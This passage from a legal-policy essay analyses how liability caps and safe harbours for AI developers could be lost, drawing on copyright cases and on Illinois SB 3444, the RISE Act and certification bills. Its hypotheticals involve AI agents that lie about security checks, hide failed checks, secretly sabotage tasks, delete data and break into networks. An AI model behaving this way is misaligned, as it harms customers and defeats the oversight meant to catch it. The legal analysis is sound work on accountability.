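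The most worrying evidence about forfeiture rules comes from cyber insurance. Trout reports that after a breach, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes requiring transparency and removing the need to prove negligence. That should help, but a liability cap that depended on what the developer knew would give the developer another reason to keep such findings out of its files.

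The nuclear record can't show that insurance would be enough without a strong regulator, because American reactors have had both. Trout doesn't claim that it would be, and accepts that private oversight might weaken the case for building up public agencies. Trout also lists the right to refuse a claim when the policyholder was grossly negligent or reckless as one of insurers' tools. If an insurer refused an AI developer's claim on those grounds, the victims of the worst conduct would be left with the least money, unless the law made the insurer pay them first and recover the money from the developer.

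## Copyright safe harbours and the problem of general knowledge

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet companies from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. These companies almost always know that some users are breaking the law, much as AI developers know that some of their models misbehave. Courts have therefore had to decide how specific a company's knowledge must be before it loses protection.

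The statute creates four safe harbours, for companies that provide internet access, store temporary copies, host users' material or run search tools. In exchange, these companies must cooperate with copyright owners and meet certain conditions, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains. A host such as YouTube loses protection if it actually knows that material is infringing, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge), and doesn't quickly remove it. The host must also act quickly when a copyright owner sends a proper notice, and it can't profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

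All four kinds of company must also adopt a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably carry it out.

### YouTube and the 79,000 clips

Viacom, the Premier League and other copyright owners sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips that appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. An adviser to Google, which bought YouTube in 2006, thought that more than 60% of the content was "premium" copyrighted material, and that the owners had authorised only a tenth of that. In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that YouTube could not lose its safe harbour because of such estimates alone.

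The judges reasoned that a host can meet its duty to remove infringing material quickly only if it knows which material to remove. Viacom wanted a host with general awareness of infringement to take "commercially reasonable steps", but the judges thought this too vague to fit the statute.

Red flag knowledge has to be just as specific as actual knowledge. But the host only needs to have been aware of facts that would have made it obvious to a reasonable person that the clip was infringing, even if the host did not realise it. This standard is close to the Restatement's intermediate form of recklessness.

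The founders' emails hurt YouTube's case more than the percentages did. In March 2006 Jawed Karim reported that clips of *South Park*, *The Daily Show* and other named programmes were still on the site, and described such content as "blatantly illegal". When Chad Hurley wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials, Steve Chen asked to leave them up for another week or two. A jury could infer from these messages that the founders knew about particular infringing clips, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge. That knowledge would still matter only if those clips were among the ones in the lawsuit. In 2013 the trial judge found that YouTube had neither known of the specific infringements nor been wilfully blind to them, and YouTube kept its protection, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube* (2013).

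### When avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge

The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it for sale in the United States. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer missed the French company's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

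The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate action to avoid learning it. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, which the Supreme Court thought too weak on both points, since a reckless defendant need not think the fact highly probable or do anything to avoid finding out. Pentalpha met the stricter test. The Court could see no reason for its chief executive to have withheld information from the lawyer except to claim ignorance later.

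An AI developer could do the same by hiring an outside tester to evaluate the payments agent without telling the tester about the 12 false reports. If the tester found nothing wrong, that result would be a poor defence.

Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary because juries can already infer actual knowledge from efforts to avoid confirming it. A legislature can avoid this dispute by writing wilful blindness into the statute. Congress didn't do so in 1998, so it was left to the Second Circuit, which held in the YouTube case that the doctrine applied, but only to specific infringements.

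Under section 512, protection also can't depend on a company monitoring its service or looking for infringement. A host with a general suspicion therefore has no duty to investigate. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, the trial judge ruled that a video site's alleged general policy of ignoring infringing music was not enough to treat it as knowing about infringing clips.

### Cox and its thirteen strikes

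Cox Communications, an internet provider, lost its safe harbour in the Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018) without any finding that it knew about a particular infringement. A music publisher had sued over subscribers who shared its songs. The knowledge test for hosts did not apply because Cox only provided internet access, but Cox still needed a policy on repeat infringers.

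Cox's written policy allowed thirteen strikes. The company ignored the first complaint about a subscriber and answered the next six with warning emails. Later complaints led to suspensions, which the subscriber could end by clicking an acknowledgement or speaking to a technician. Cox considered terminating the account only after the thirteenth complaint, and it reset the count every six months.

In practice Cox was even more lenient. In 2009 the manager of the team responsible told staff that they could reconnect terminated subscribers and restart the count, calling this an "unwritten semi-policy". Cox dropped the practice in September 2012, but terminations then fell from an average of 15.5 a month to fewer than one. Over the next two years it terminated 21 subscribers, at least 17 of them for late payment or heavy data use, while issuing more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions.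 A manager spared one subscriber who had already received a final warning, noting that the customer paid over $400 a month. Cox also deleted millions of notices from BMG's agent without opening them, because they contained settlement offers.

Cox replied that the emails didn't prove it knew of repeat infringement. The Fourth Circuit said this was irrelevant, because Cox had the burden of showing that it had carried out its policy. Cox had no such evidence, so it lost the safe harbour. This exposed it to every claim from that period, whereas YouTube had risked losing protection only for the clips it knew about. Record companies later relied on the same ruling in their own case.

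Losing the safe harbour didn't settle whether Cox was liable. The same judges threw out the jury's $25 million award because the trial judge had let jurors find Cox liable if it "should have known" about the infringement. They required actual knowledge of specific infringements, or wilful blindness to them. The knowledge had to be specific enough that the defendant "could do something about it".

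### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

In the record companies' case, Sony and others had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices over two years. In that time, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

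On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a customer it knows will infringe is not enough, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. The ruling did not change the conditions of section 512, and Cox still didn't qualify for its protection, but it no longer needed that protection because it wasn't liable for its users' infringement.

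Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but warned that the majority's rule would make the safe harbour obsolete. She thought internet providers no longer had much reason to act against infringers. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) disagree in *Getting Online Copyright Right*. They argue that Congress meant section 512 to protect companies while courts worked out the rules on liability, so its conditions were never meant to define companies' legal obligations. They accept that an internet provider would now escape liability even if a customer announced that they intended to pirate, but say a power company would also escape liability in that situation.

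Ochoa expects hosts to keep following the takedown rules, because they can still face other copyright claims that require no knowledge or intent. That seems right, and it suggests that Sotomayor's warning applies mainly to companies that only provide access.

Legislators working on AI should take the warning seriously, because a safe harbour influences only companies that fear liability without it. If courts make negligence by AI developers very hard to prove, few developers will run costly tests or accept audits in exchange for protection from liability. The ruling will make it harder to sue AI companies over copyright infringement by their users, but it doesn't decide who is liable when an AI agent lies to a customer.

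### Three levels of knowledge about a model

The copyright cases suggest distinguishing three things the developer of the payments agent might know. The consequences below are one way to write the rule.

| What the developer knows | What it should have to do | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI models in general sometimes deceive people | Test its own model for deception | It keeps the cap, unless the law separately requires the tests |
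| This model sometimes lies about security checks | Keep it away from those checks or verify its reports, and warn customers | It loses the cap for harm from those lies |
| The agent is hiding a failed check from a customer now | Stop the agent, tell the customer and look for the same failure elsewhere | It loses the cap for harm that prompt action would have prevented |

A developer should not lose a liability cap just because it knows that some users will misuse its model. The Fourth Circuit rejected this kind of general knowledge as a basis for copyright liability because a seller may know that some customers will misuse a product without knowing which ones.

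Knowledge about a class of tasks is the hardest case. A court that applied the YouTube ruling literally would probably call the 12 false reports general knowledge, because the developer knows the failure rate but not which customer will suffer, and YouTube kept its protection despite far worse percentages. But that ruling relied on the fact that YouTube couldn't remove infringing clips without identifying them, whereas the developer can stop its agent from handling security checks without knowing which check would go wrong. The *BMG* test gives a better answer, since the developer knows enough to do something about it.

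A drafter would still have to say how broad a class of tasks can be, since "tasks in which lying might be useful" covers nearly everything an agent does. A workable limit would count a class as specific if the developer can restrict or check the model's work on those tasks without withdrawing the whole product. A developer that took reasonable precautions would keep its cap even if they failed to stop one of the lies.

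A live failure is the closest equivalent to an infringing clip, and the developer should have to act almost immediately. However, stopping the failure at one company may not be enough, because the same model may be in use by thousands of other customers. Once the developer confirms that the agent hid a failed check at one company, it has good reason to suspect the same problem at the others.

Legislators would also have to decide whose warnings count. Under the Ninth Circuit's guidance for juries in copyright cases, *Limitation on Liability for Information Residing on Systems or Networks*, a notice from someone other than the copyright owner doesn't give the host actual knowledge. That rule makes sense for copyright, because outsiders may not know who has permission to use a song, but it would be a poor one for AI, where a customer or an independent researcher may be the first to notice that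 an agent is lying.

### Does a knowledge test reward not looking?

Karim's report shows how a knowledge test can discourage a company from looking for problems. He had searched YouTube for infringing programmes and suggested removing some before anyone complained, and his report became some of the best evidence against the company.

Wilful blindness would cover only some of these developers. It should cover one that deletes customers' complaints unread, since the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could find Cox wilfully blind for deleting the notices. But a developer that never thought of the test hasn't deliberately avoided it. Rare failures are also hard to fit into the doctrine, which requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. A developer may think there is a 5% chance that its agent has a dangerous habit, which is easily enough to justify a test but far too low to meet that requirement.

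A red flag knowledge test can remove the safe harbour only if someone at the developer has read the transcripts, even if they dismissed them. The test requires the developer to be aware of the facts that make the failure obvious, so it doesn't cover a developer where nobody has read them.

A duty to test and monitor closes much more of the gap. Congress ruled out such a duty as a condition of protection for hosts, but it could impose one on AI developers. Claimants could then compare the tests the law required with the tests the developer ran, without having to prove what anyone at the developer suspected. As in *BMG*, the developer should have to show that it did the required testing and monitoring.

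The duty needs some content that the developer doesn't set itself, though. The Fourth Circuit gave internet providers flexibility in writing their policies, and it faulted Cox for failing to carry out its policy rather than for allowing thirteen strikes. A similar rule would let a developer keep its liability protection by following a very lax protocol it wrote itself. Even a demanding list of tests won't cover every dangerous habit, so the law would still need to count constructive knowledge.

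### Hosts store other people's material

Section 512 protects hosts against copyright claims over material they store at a user's direction. YouTube didn't make the programmes that its users uploaded. An AI developer trains the model, chooses its safeguards and decides what it may do, so the developer is much more responsible for a false statement the model produces than YouTube was for a pirated episode.

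Under section 512, a host that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to control it can lose protection without knowing about any specific item. The Second Circuit said that control requires more than being able to remove material, and gave the example of a service that issued detailed instructions about the layout, appearance and content of its users' websites. A developer usually has far more influence over its model than that service had over those websites, and customers pay to use the model. If Congress applied the same principle to AI, most developers would fall outside the safe harbour regardless of what they knew.

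The comparison with hosts works better for deliberate misuse than for misalignment. If a criminal gets a model to write malicious software, the criminal chose the harm, and the victim can at least in theory sue the criminal instead of the developer. When the payments agent lies without anyone asking it to, no user has made a comparable choice. A safe harbour could reasonably require more specific knowledge before a developer loses protection for a user's crime than for its own model's misalignment.

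A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can do less with its knowledge, because anyone can then run a copy on their own computers and the developer can't switch those copies off. Its position is closer to that of Sony, which had no further control over video recorders once it had sold them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that Sony wasn't liable for its customers' copying. A developer that has released its weights could still warn users and publish a corrected version, but a duty to stop a failing agent would mean little. A forfeiture rule would therefore have to depend mainly on what the developer knew and had tested before releasing the weights.

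## The Illinois bill to shield frontier developers

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would have shielded the developer of a frontier model from liability if the model caused a large enough disaster. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published certain documents and "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm. The six-page text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), leaves most of the hard questions about forfeiture to the courts.

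### Protection that starts at a billion dollars

The bill covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. It protects only the developer, so victims could still sue the business that deployed the model or the criminal who misused it.

The shield applies to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting, with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Much of what people fear from misaligned models would fall under the second condition.

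Unlike a cap, this bill would leave the developer fully liable for smaller losses and remove its liability for the largest. A developer whose carelessness led to a $900 million loss would owe all of it, but if the loss were $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing. The developer would therefore end up trying to prove that the damage was worse than the victims claimed.

The bill also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model defrauded 100,000 people of $10,000 each over a year, the developer could add the losses together to reach $1 billion and claim immunity from lawsuits by all of them. A court might refuse to allow this, but the definition doesn't rule it out.

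The requirement of criminal conduct also has the strange effect that a developer may be better protected when its model causes harm on purpose than when it does so by mistake. If a model destroys a company's records through an innocent mistake, the shield doesn't apply and the developer faces an ordinary negligence claim, but the developer may be immune if the model destroys them on purpose. To qualify, the developer would also have to show that no human was meaningfully supervising the model, which a company would not normally want to prove about its own product.

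### What the developer has to publish

A developer must publish a safety and security protocol and have "adhered to" it before release. The protocol has to summarise how the developer tests for critical harm, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks, whether outsiders check its work and how it will monitor a model that it deploys itself. But the bill sets no minimum for any of these. For each risk threshold, the developer need only give "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". A developer can therefore write a protocol that commits it to little and is easy to adhere to.

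Cox lost its copyright safe harbour because it ignored its own policy, and a developer that ignored its own protocol before release would likewise lose the bill's liability shield. The bill does not require developers to keep following their protocols after release. A developer could promise to monitor for sabotage, switch off the monitoring a week after launch and still meet the condition, although switching it off might be evidence of recklessness.

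At release, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its test results and what it did about the risks it found. It may redact either document to protect the model's security, trade secrets or proprietary information, and it doesn't have to keep the full version or say what it removed. A developer could plausibly black out a finding that its model sabotages certain tasks, arguing that attackers might exploit the weakness. Claimants could reply that a report without the finding no longer summarises the results. If they were right, the developer would lose the shield without any proof of recklessness.

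A developer can skip both documents if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated. This exception is poorly suited to misalignment, because a new model may have developed dangerous behavior that nobody will foresee without testing the model.

Developers that have already written a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that gives a federal agency access to their models for evaluation. Compliance with another state's similar framework also counts. These routes would have required the largest companies to do very little extra, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and California's SB 53 already required them to publish safety frameworks.

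A worse drafting problem is that a developer taking the European or federal route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the recklessness test as well as the publishing requirements. Read literally, the bill would let a reckless developer with a federal testing agreement keep its immunity. A court would probably reject that reading, since recklessness is a state of mind rather than a requirement a company can comply with. But the bill's official synopsis doesn't rule it out, and with billions of dollars at stake, a developer's lawyers would try it.

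A developer that takes the federal route must certify to the state's attorney general that its agreement qualifies. A materially false certification would violate the Act, but the bill provides no penalty for it and doesn't say that the developer would lose its shield.

### What it means to cause a catastrophe recklessly

The bill does not define "recklessly", but Illinois's Criminal Code does. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from reasonable care. This is the subjective form of recklessness, so a developer that never noticed the risk would keep its shield.

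Illinois civil courts more often ask whether conduct was "wilful and wanton", a looser concept that includes reckless disregard for other people's safety. In *Schneiderman v. Interstate Transit Lines* (1946), the state's Supreme Court said that such conduct can include failing, through recklessness or carelessness, to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. On that approach, a developer that never read its transcripts could forfeit the shield.

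The bill does not say whether recklessness has its civil or criminal meaning, though one more sentence could have settled this. The bill concerns civil liability, which favours the civil meaning. However, its definition of critical harm refers to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or negligence", and courts usually assume that a statute uses a word consistently. The criminal meaning therefore seems somewhat more likely.

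The bill also leaves unclear what the developer must have been reckless about. Suppose managers release a model knowing that it may do $10 million of damage, and it does $2 billion. They were arguably reckless about the release, but they may never have considered a catastrophe. The bill withholds protection from a developer that recklessly caused "the critical harms", and harm below $1 billion isn't critical unless at least 100 people die or suffer serious injury. The wording therefore suggests that the developer must have disregarded a risk of harm that large. English judges had a similar argument over "such loss" in the shipping convention, but it concerned the type of loss and the victim's identity. In Illinois the argument would be about the size of the loss, and developers would benefit from never having estimated how bad an accident could be.

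Still, this test is much easier for claimants to meet than the shipping convention's. They would need to show that the developer knew of a substantial risk, which can be well below an even chance, whereas under the convention they must show that the shipowner knew the loss would probably happen. If the head of safety in the payments case understood that false security reports could cost customers billions, and approved the release to meet a launch date, the developer would probably lose this shield.

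The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof, which could decide many cases. Illinois courts generally make a public body that claims statutory immunity prove that it qualifies. By analogy, the developer would have to prove that it published and followed its protocol. Claimants could argue that the developer must also prove that it wasn't reckless, because the bill lists that condition in the same sentence. But courts often expect a claimant who alleges recklessness to plead and prove it, and a judge could easily follow that practice here.

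Illinois law also has several rules for whose recklessness counts as a company's. An employer is ordinarily liable for anything its employees do in the course of their work. Punitive damages generally require that a manager did the wrong or that management authorised or approved it. For most crimes, the conduct that counts is that of the board or a senior agent with managerial authority. The first rule fits best, because claimants would be seeking compensation, not punishment. A developer would reply that the bill refers to what "the developer" did, and that a junior engineer is not the developer.

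### Sabotage that the developer had reported

Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 maintenance tasks and finds that it secretly damaged the work in five. The developer reports this, follows its protocol and releases the model, and customers give it a million tasks a day. At a company that stores other firms' data, the model deletes the live records and the backups, causing $2 billion of damage before anyone notices.

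If no human was meaningfully supervising the model, this is probably critical harm, since a person who did the same would probably be guilty of computer tampering. Claimants might try to avoid the shield by arguing that most of the $2 billion was lost business, so the damage to property rights was less than $1 billion. If that fails, the case depends on whether the developer was reckless.

The developer would say that none of the five incidents came close to destroying a company's data, and that it knew the model might spoil some work but nobody there expected a loss of $1 billion. It would add that the legislature offered protection in exchange for disclosure. If the disclosure itself proved recklessness, companies that reported honestly would lose the shield, while those that never ran the test would keep it.

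Claimants would answer, correctly, that publication and the absence of recklessness are separate conditions, and that meeting one can't excuse failing the other. They would use the report to prove that the developer knew about the sabotage, and then point to the scale of use. At the rate seen in testing, a million tasks a day would mean about 2,500 acts of sabotage a day. A developer that knew customers were letting the model work unsupervised on critical systems would have good reason to expect that one of those acts would eventually be disastrous. A report on a website also doesn't help firms whose data the model destroyed if they didn't know their storage company was using the model.

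On these facts alone, the developer would probably keep its shield under the criminal definition, because the report proves only that it knew about sabotage in general, not about a risk of catastrophe. If an internal message had warned that the model could wipe out a customer's backups, the developer would probably lose the shield unless it then took serious precautions. Under the civil definition, the claimants would have a good chance of getting the case to a jury even without the message. The bill has no cap, compensation fund or compulsory insurance, so the victims would recover either $2 billion or nothing from the developer.

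The Illinois shield might not apply to injuries in other states, though. Courts usually apply the law of the place where an injury happened unless another state has a closer connection to the case. A hospital in Texas that lost its records could therefore argue that Texas law governed its claim.

### A model that does harm before release

The bill ties its publishing conditions to the model's release. The developer must follow its protocol before release and publish its report "at the time of" release. But a model can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and the developer may then decide never to release it.

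For an unreleased model, the bill could be read to mean that the developer can't meet the conditions, so it has no shield and ordinary law applies. Alternatively, a court could hold that no report was due yet, so the developer hasn't broken any condition. That would give the strongest protection to the models the public knows least about. A developer with a federal agreement or a European commitment could try to avoid the problem, because neither route depends on release. The definition of critical harm doesn't mention release either.

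The bill is better read as denying the shield to a developer that has published nothing about a model, because it offers immunity in exchange for publication. A drafter who wanted to protect testing would need separate conditions for it, such as keeping the model isolated from outside networks.

### What OpenAI supported

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in the spring. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site summarising reports by Wired and Politico, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team warned against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules and argued that state laws could help if they moved towards a common federal system. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

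In May, after much criticism, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the bill's liability safe harbour. She said the company had been "silent" on that provision and some people had taken this as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the statement from the newsletter Transformer.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Under SB 3444, developers have to publish a protocol and report only if they want the liability shield. Without the shield, the bill would contain almost nothing except a duty to file an honest certification about a federal agreement. OpenAI may well have cared most about consistent rules, but it backed a bill whose only substantial effect was to limit liability.

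Anthropic began opposing the bill in April. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because the bill's shield has an exception for recklessness and covers only harm above a high threshold. Gizmodo relayed a report that Anthropic was also working privately to change or kill the bill.

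### How low was the bar?

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Fortune that the bill set the bar "very low". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported her as saying that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Her comparison with dangerous activities is weaker than her point about proof, because courts have not put AI development in that category and may never do so. But even compared with ordinary negligence law, the bill would have excused a great deal of careless conduct.

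Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. He also objected to borrowing the nuclear industry's arrangement without its regulation. He told Politico that scientists broadly know what rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no comparable agreement about AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time. He suggested compulsory insurance as a better step, since insurers would then have to work out what the risks are.

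Weil's objection is the most damaging because better drafting would not answer it. Even if a legislature defined recklessness, assigned the burden of proof and limited the shield to single incidents, the developer would still get immunity for publishing documents that it mostly had to publish anyway.

The bill had little political support. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, was about a general exemption, broader than the one in the bill, but the margin is too wide for that to matter much. By mid-April Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that a final version would include sweeping liability relief.

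### SB 3261 and what Illinois enacted

Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a day before SB 3444. Her bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have imposed duties on large developers without offering them protection in return. The table also draws on HB 4705, a House bill with the same title and synopsis.

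| Issue | SB 3444 | SB 3261 and HB 4705 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | A condition of the shield | Compulsory |
| What the plan must achieve | No minimum | If it works, it must prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk |
| Releasing a dangerous model | No prohibition | Banned if it would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk |
| Use inside the company | Not mentioned | The plan must cover it, and the ban applies to it too |
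| Redactions | No explanation required | The developer must explain them and keep the original for five years |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year |
| Victims' lawsuits | Barred for critical harm without intent or recklessness | Not mentioned |

Munis reported that SB 3261 would make developers liable if a model seriously harmed a child. The text of HB 4705 doesn't support this. It requires companies to report such incidents, and the only financial sanctions it contains are civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers. The bill lets only the attorney general collect them.

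The ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk could still have helped victims. Illinois courts generally treat the breach of a safety statute as initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. Breaching the ban would be a poor ground for forfeiture, though, because creating an "unreasonable" risk is nearly the same as negligence.

SB 3444 has not reached a full Senate vote. Its committee deadline moved four times, and when the last one passed on 22 May, the bill went back to the Assignments committee, which decides whether bills get a hearing, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. No later action is known. The bill could in theory still advance until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

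By May, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a third bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave victims no new right to sue over violations but expressly preserved their existing rights and remedies.

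## The RISE Act, certification schemes and bills that offer no shield

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (S. 2081) in June 2025, eight months before SB 3444 appeared in Illinois. Like SB 3444, the RISE Act gives developers immunity if they publish certain documents and aren't reckless. But its immunity covers a much narrower set of accidents and requires more disclosure, and developers can lose it if their disclosures go out of date.

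### Immunity when a professional uses the model

Under the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer is immune from civil liability for "errors" its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Such a professional must hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. Doctors, lawyers and many accountants and engineers qualify. Most programmers and computer security staff don't, because their work requires no licence.

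The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that this discourages investment. Professionals would still have to check a model's output and stand behind their advice, so a patient could sue a doctor who carelessly followed a false answer. But if a careful doctor would have missed the error too, the doctor wasn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient recovers nothing from either.

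The definition of "error" covers only some misaligned behaviour. It includes any output or action that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A model's false claim to a doctor that it had checked a patient's records would easily qualify. If the model broke into another hospital's network to fetch those records, the definition probably wouldn't apply, because a break-in is not obviously false or incomplete, and the developer would then face an ordinary lawsuit.

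### What the developer has to disclose

Before deployment the developer must publish a model card describing the training data, evaluations, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". This standard improves on the Illinois bill, which set no minimum for its safety protocol, but a developer could still test its model poorly if its competitors did too.

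The developer must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape how the product behaves, including hidden prompts, any constitution used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer can redact only the specification, and only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The Illinois bill also allowed redactions for security reasons.

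Developers must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use". The word "known" again favours developers that run few tests, and the requirement to match competitors' model cards only partly corrects this.

Recklessness or wilful misconduct ends the immunity, but the Act defines neither. It also doesn't bar state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer that lied in its model card could face a fraud claim even if it kept its immunity from negligence claims. Claimants would presumably argue that it had lost that immunity too, because a false card doesn't meet the publication requirement.

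### Thirty days to update

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a "new and material failure mode". A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if the missing update proximately causes harm after that date.

Suppose the Act is in force in 2027, and a developer sells doctors a model that checks patients' records for dangerous drug combinations. The developer releases the model on 1 March with complete documents. On 10 April its testers find that the model sometimes reports having checked records it couldn't open. The deadline for an update is 10 May, but the developer doesn't publish a warning until 1 June.

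| Date | What happens | Is the developer immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | A doctor relies on a false report, and a patient is injured | Yes. The developer did not yet know of the failure |
| 25 April | The same failure injures a second patient | Yes, unless the developer was reckless. It still has 15 days to update |
| 20 May | The same failure injures a third patient, whose doctor would have checked by hand if warned | No. The missing warning caused the injury |
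| 21 May | The model misreads a dose on a scanned form, injuring a fourth patient | Probably. A warning about unopened records would have made no difference |
| 22 May | Someone uses the model at home, without a doctor, and takes a dangerous combination | No. The immunity never covered this use |
| 5 June | The original failure injures another patient, whose doctor ignored the new warning | Probably. The doctor had the warning by then |

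The injury on 25 April is the hardest case. The developer knows that its model gives false reports about safety checks and hasn't told the doctors who rely on it. The 30-day deadline is for updating documents, so it shouldn't excuse managers who understood the danger to patients and kept quiet. Claimants could argue that their silence was reckless, which would end the immunity at once. They would have a weaker case if the testers had reported the problem and the managers were still trying to work out how serious it was. A better rule would require the developer to warn users of dangerous failures within days and allow a month for the rest.

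The fourth patient might also have an argument. Under the Act, immunity "relating to" a product "shall not apply to a developer" whose late update causes harm, and the text doesn't limit this exception to claims by people harmed by the missing update. Read literally, the Act could strip the developer of immunity for every error the product makes, including the misread dose, because of the third patient's injury. A court might well reject that reading as disproportionate, but one more clause in the Act would have settled the question.

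The Act also doesn't specify whose discovery counts. If a junior tester saw the failure on 10 April and a manager first heard of it on 15 May, the developer would argue that it had until 14 June. And because the deadline runs only from discovery, a developer whose staff never read the test transcripts might never have one. American oil spill law avoids this by also covering companies that had "reason to know" of a spill.

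The Act would probably not protect the developer of the payments agent in the earlier examples, because a company's own payments staff aren't usually licensed professionals serving a client. If an accounting firm had been using the agent for a client, the developer could claim immunity, but its head of safety was probably reckless in knowingly approving the release, which would forfeit that immunity.

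The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and no later action is known. No vote had taken place by 1 December 2025, the date the bill was meant to take effect. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Certification in California

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. As first proposed, the bill gave the developer of a certified model a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage.

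Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued for such a system in 2025 on the grounds that private bodies could hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a government agency. The government would supervise these bodies, and developers would join voluntarily in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Ball's version protected developers from liability for their customers' misuse of a model, so it would fit misalignment much less well than the California wording.

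A developer would lose this kind of protection if it lost its certificate. The claimant wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew, but would need the inspector to have found the problem and acted on it. If the developer of the payments agent discovered the 12 false reports a week after certification, it could keep its defence until somebody withdrew the certificate. A certification scheme needs a separate rule that removes protection from a developer that hides a dangerous result from its inspector. It also needs strict supervision of the inspectors, who might otherwise compete for developers' business by lowering their standards. SB 813 is not known to have become law.

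Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked on a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require inspections without offering developers a liability shield in return. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from Trahan's office, every large frontier developer would have to hire federally licensed verification organisations to continually assess whether it was keeping catastrophic risks, including loss of control, at acceptable levels. The draft would preserve victims' common law remedies, including product liability claims.

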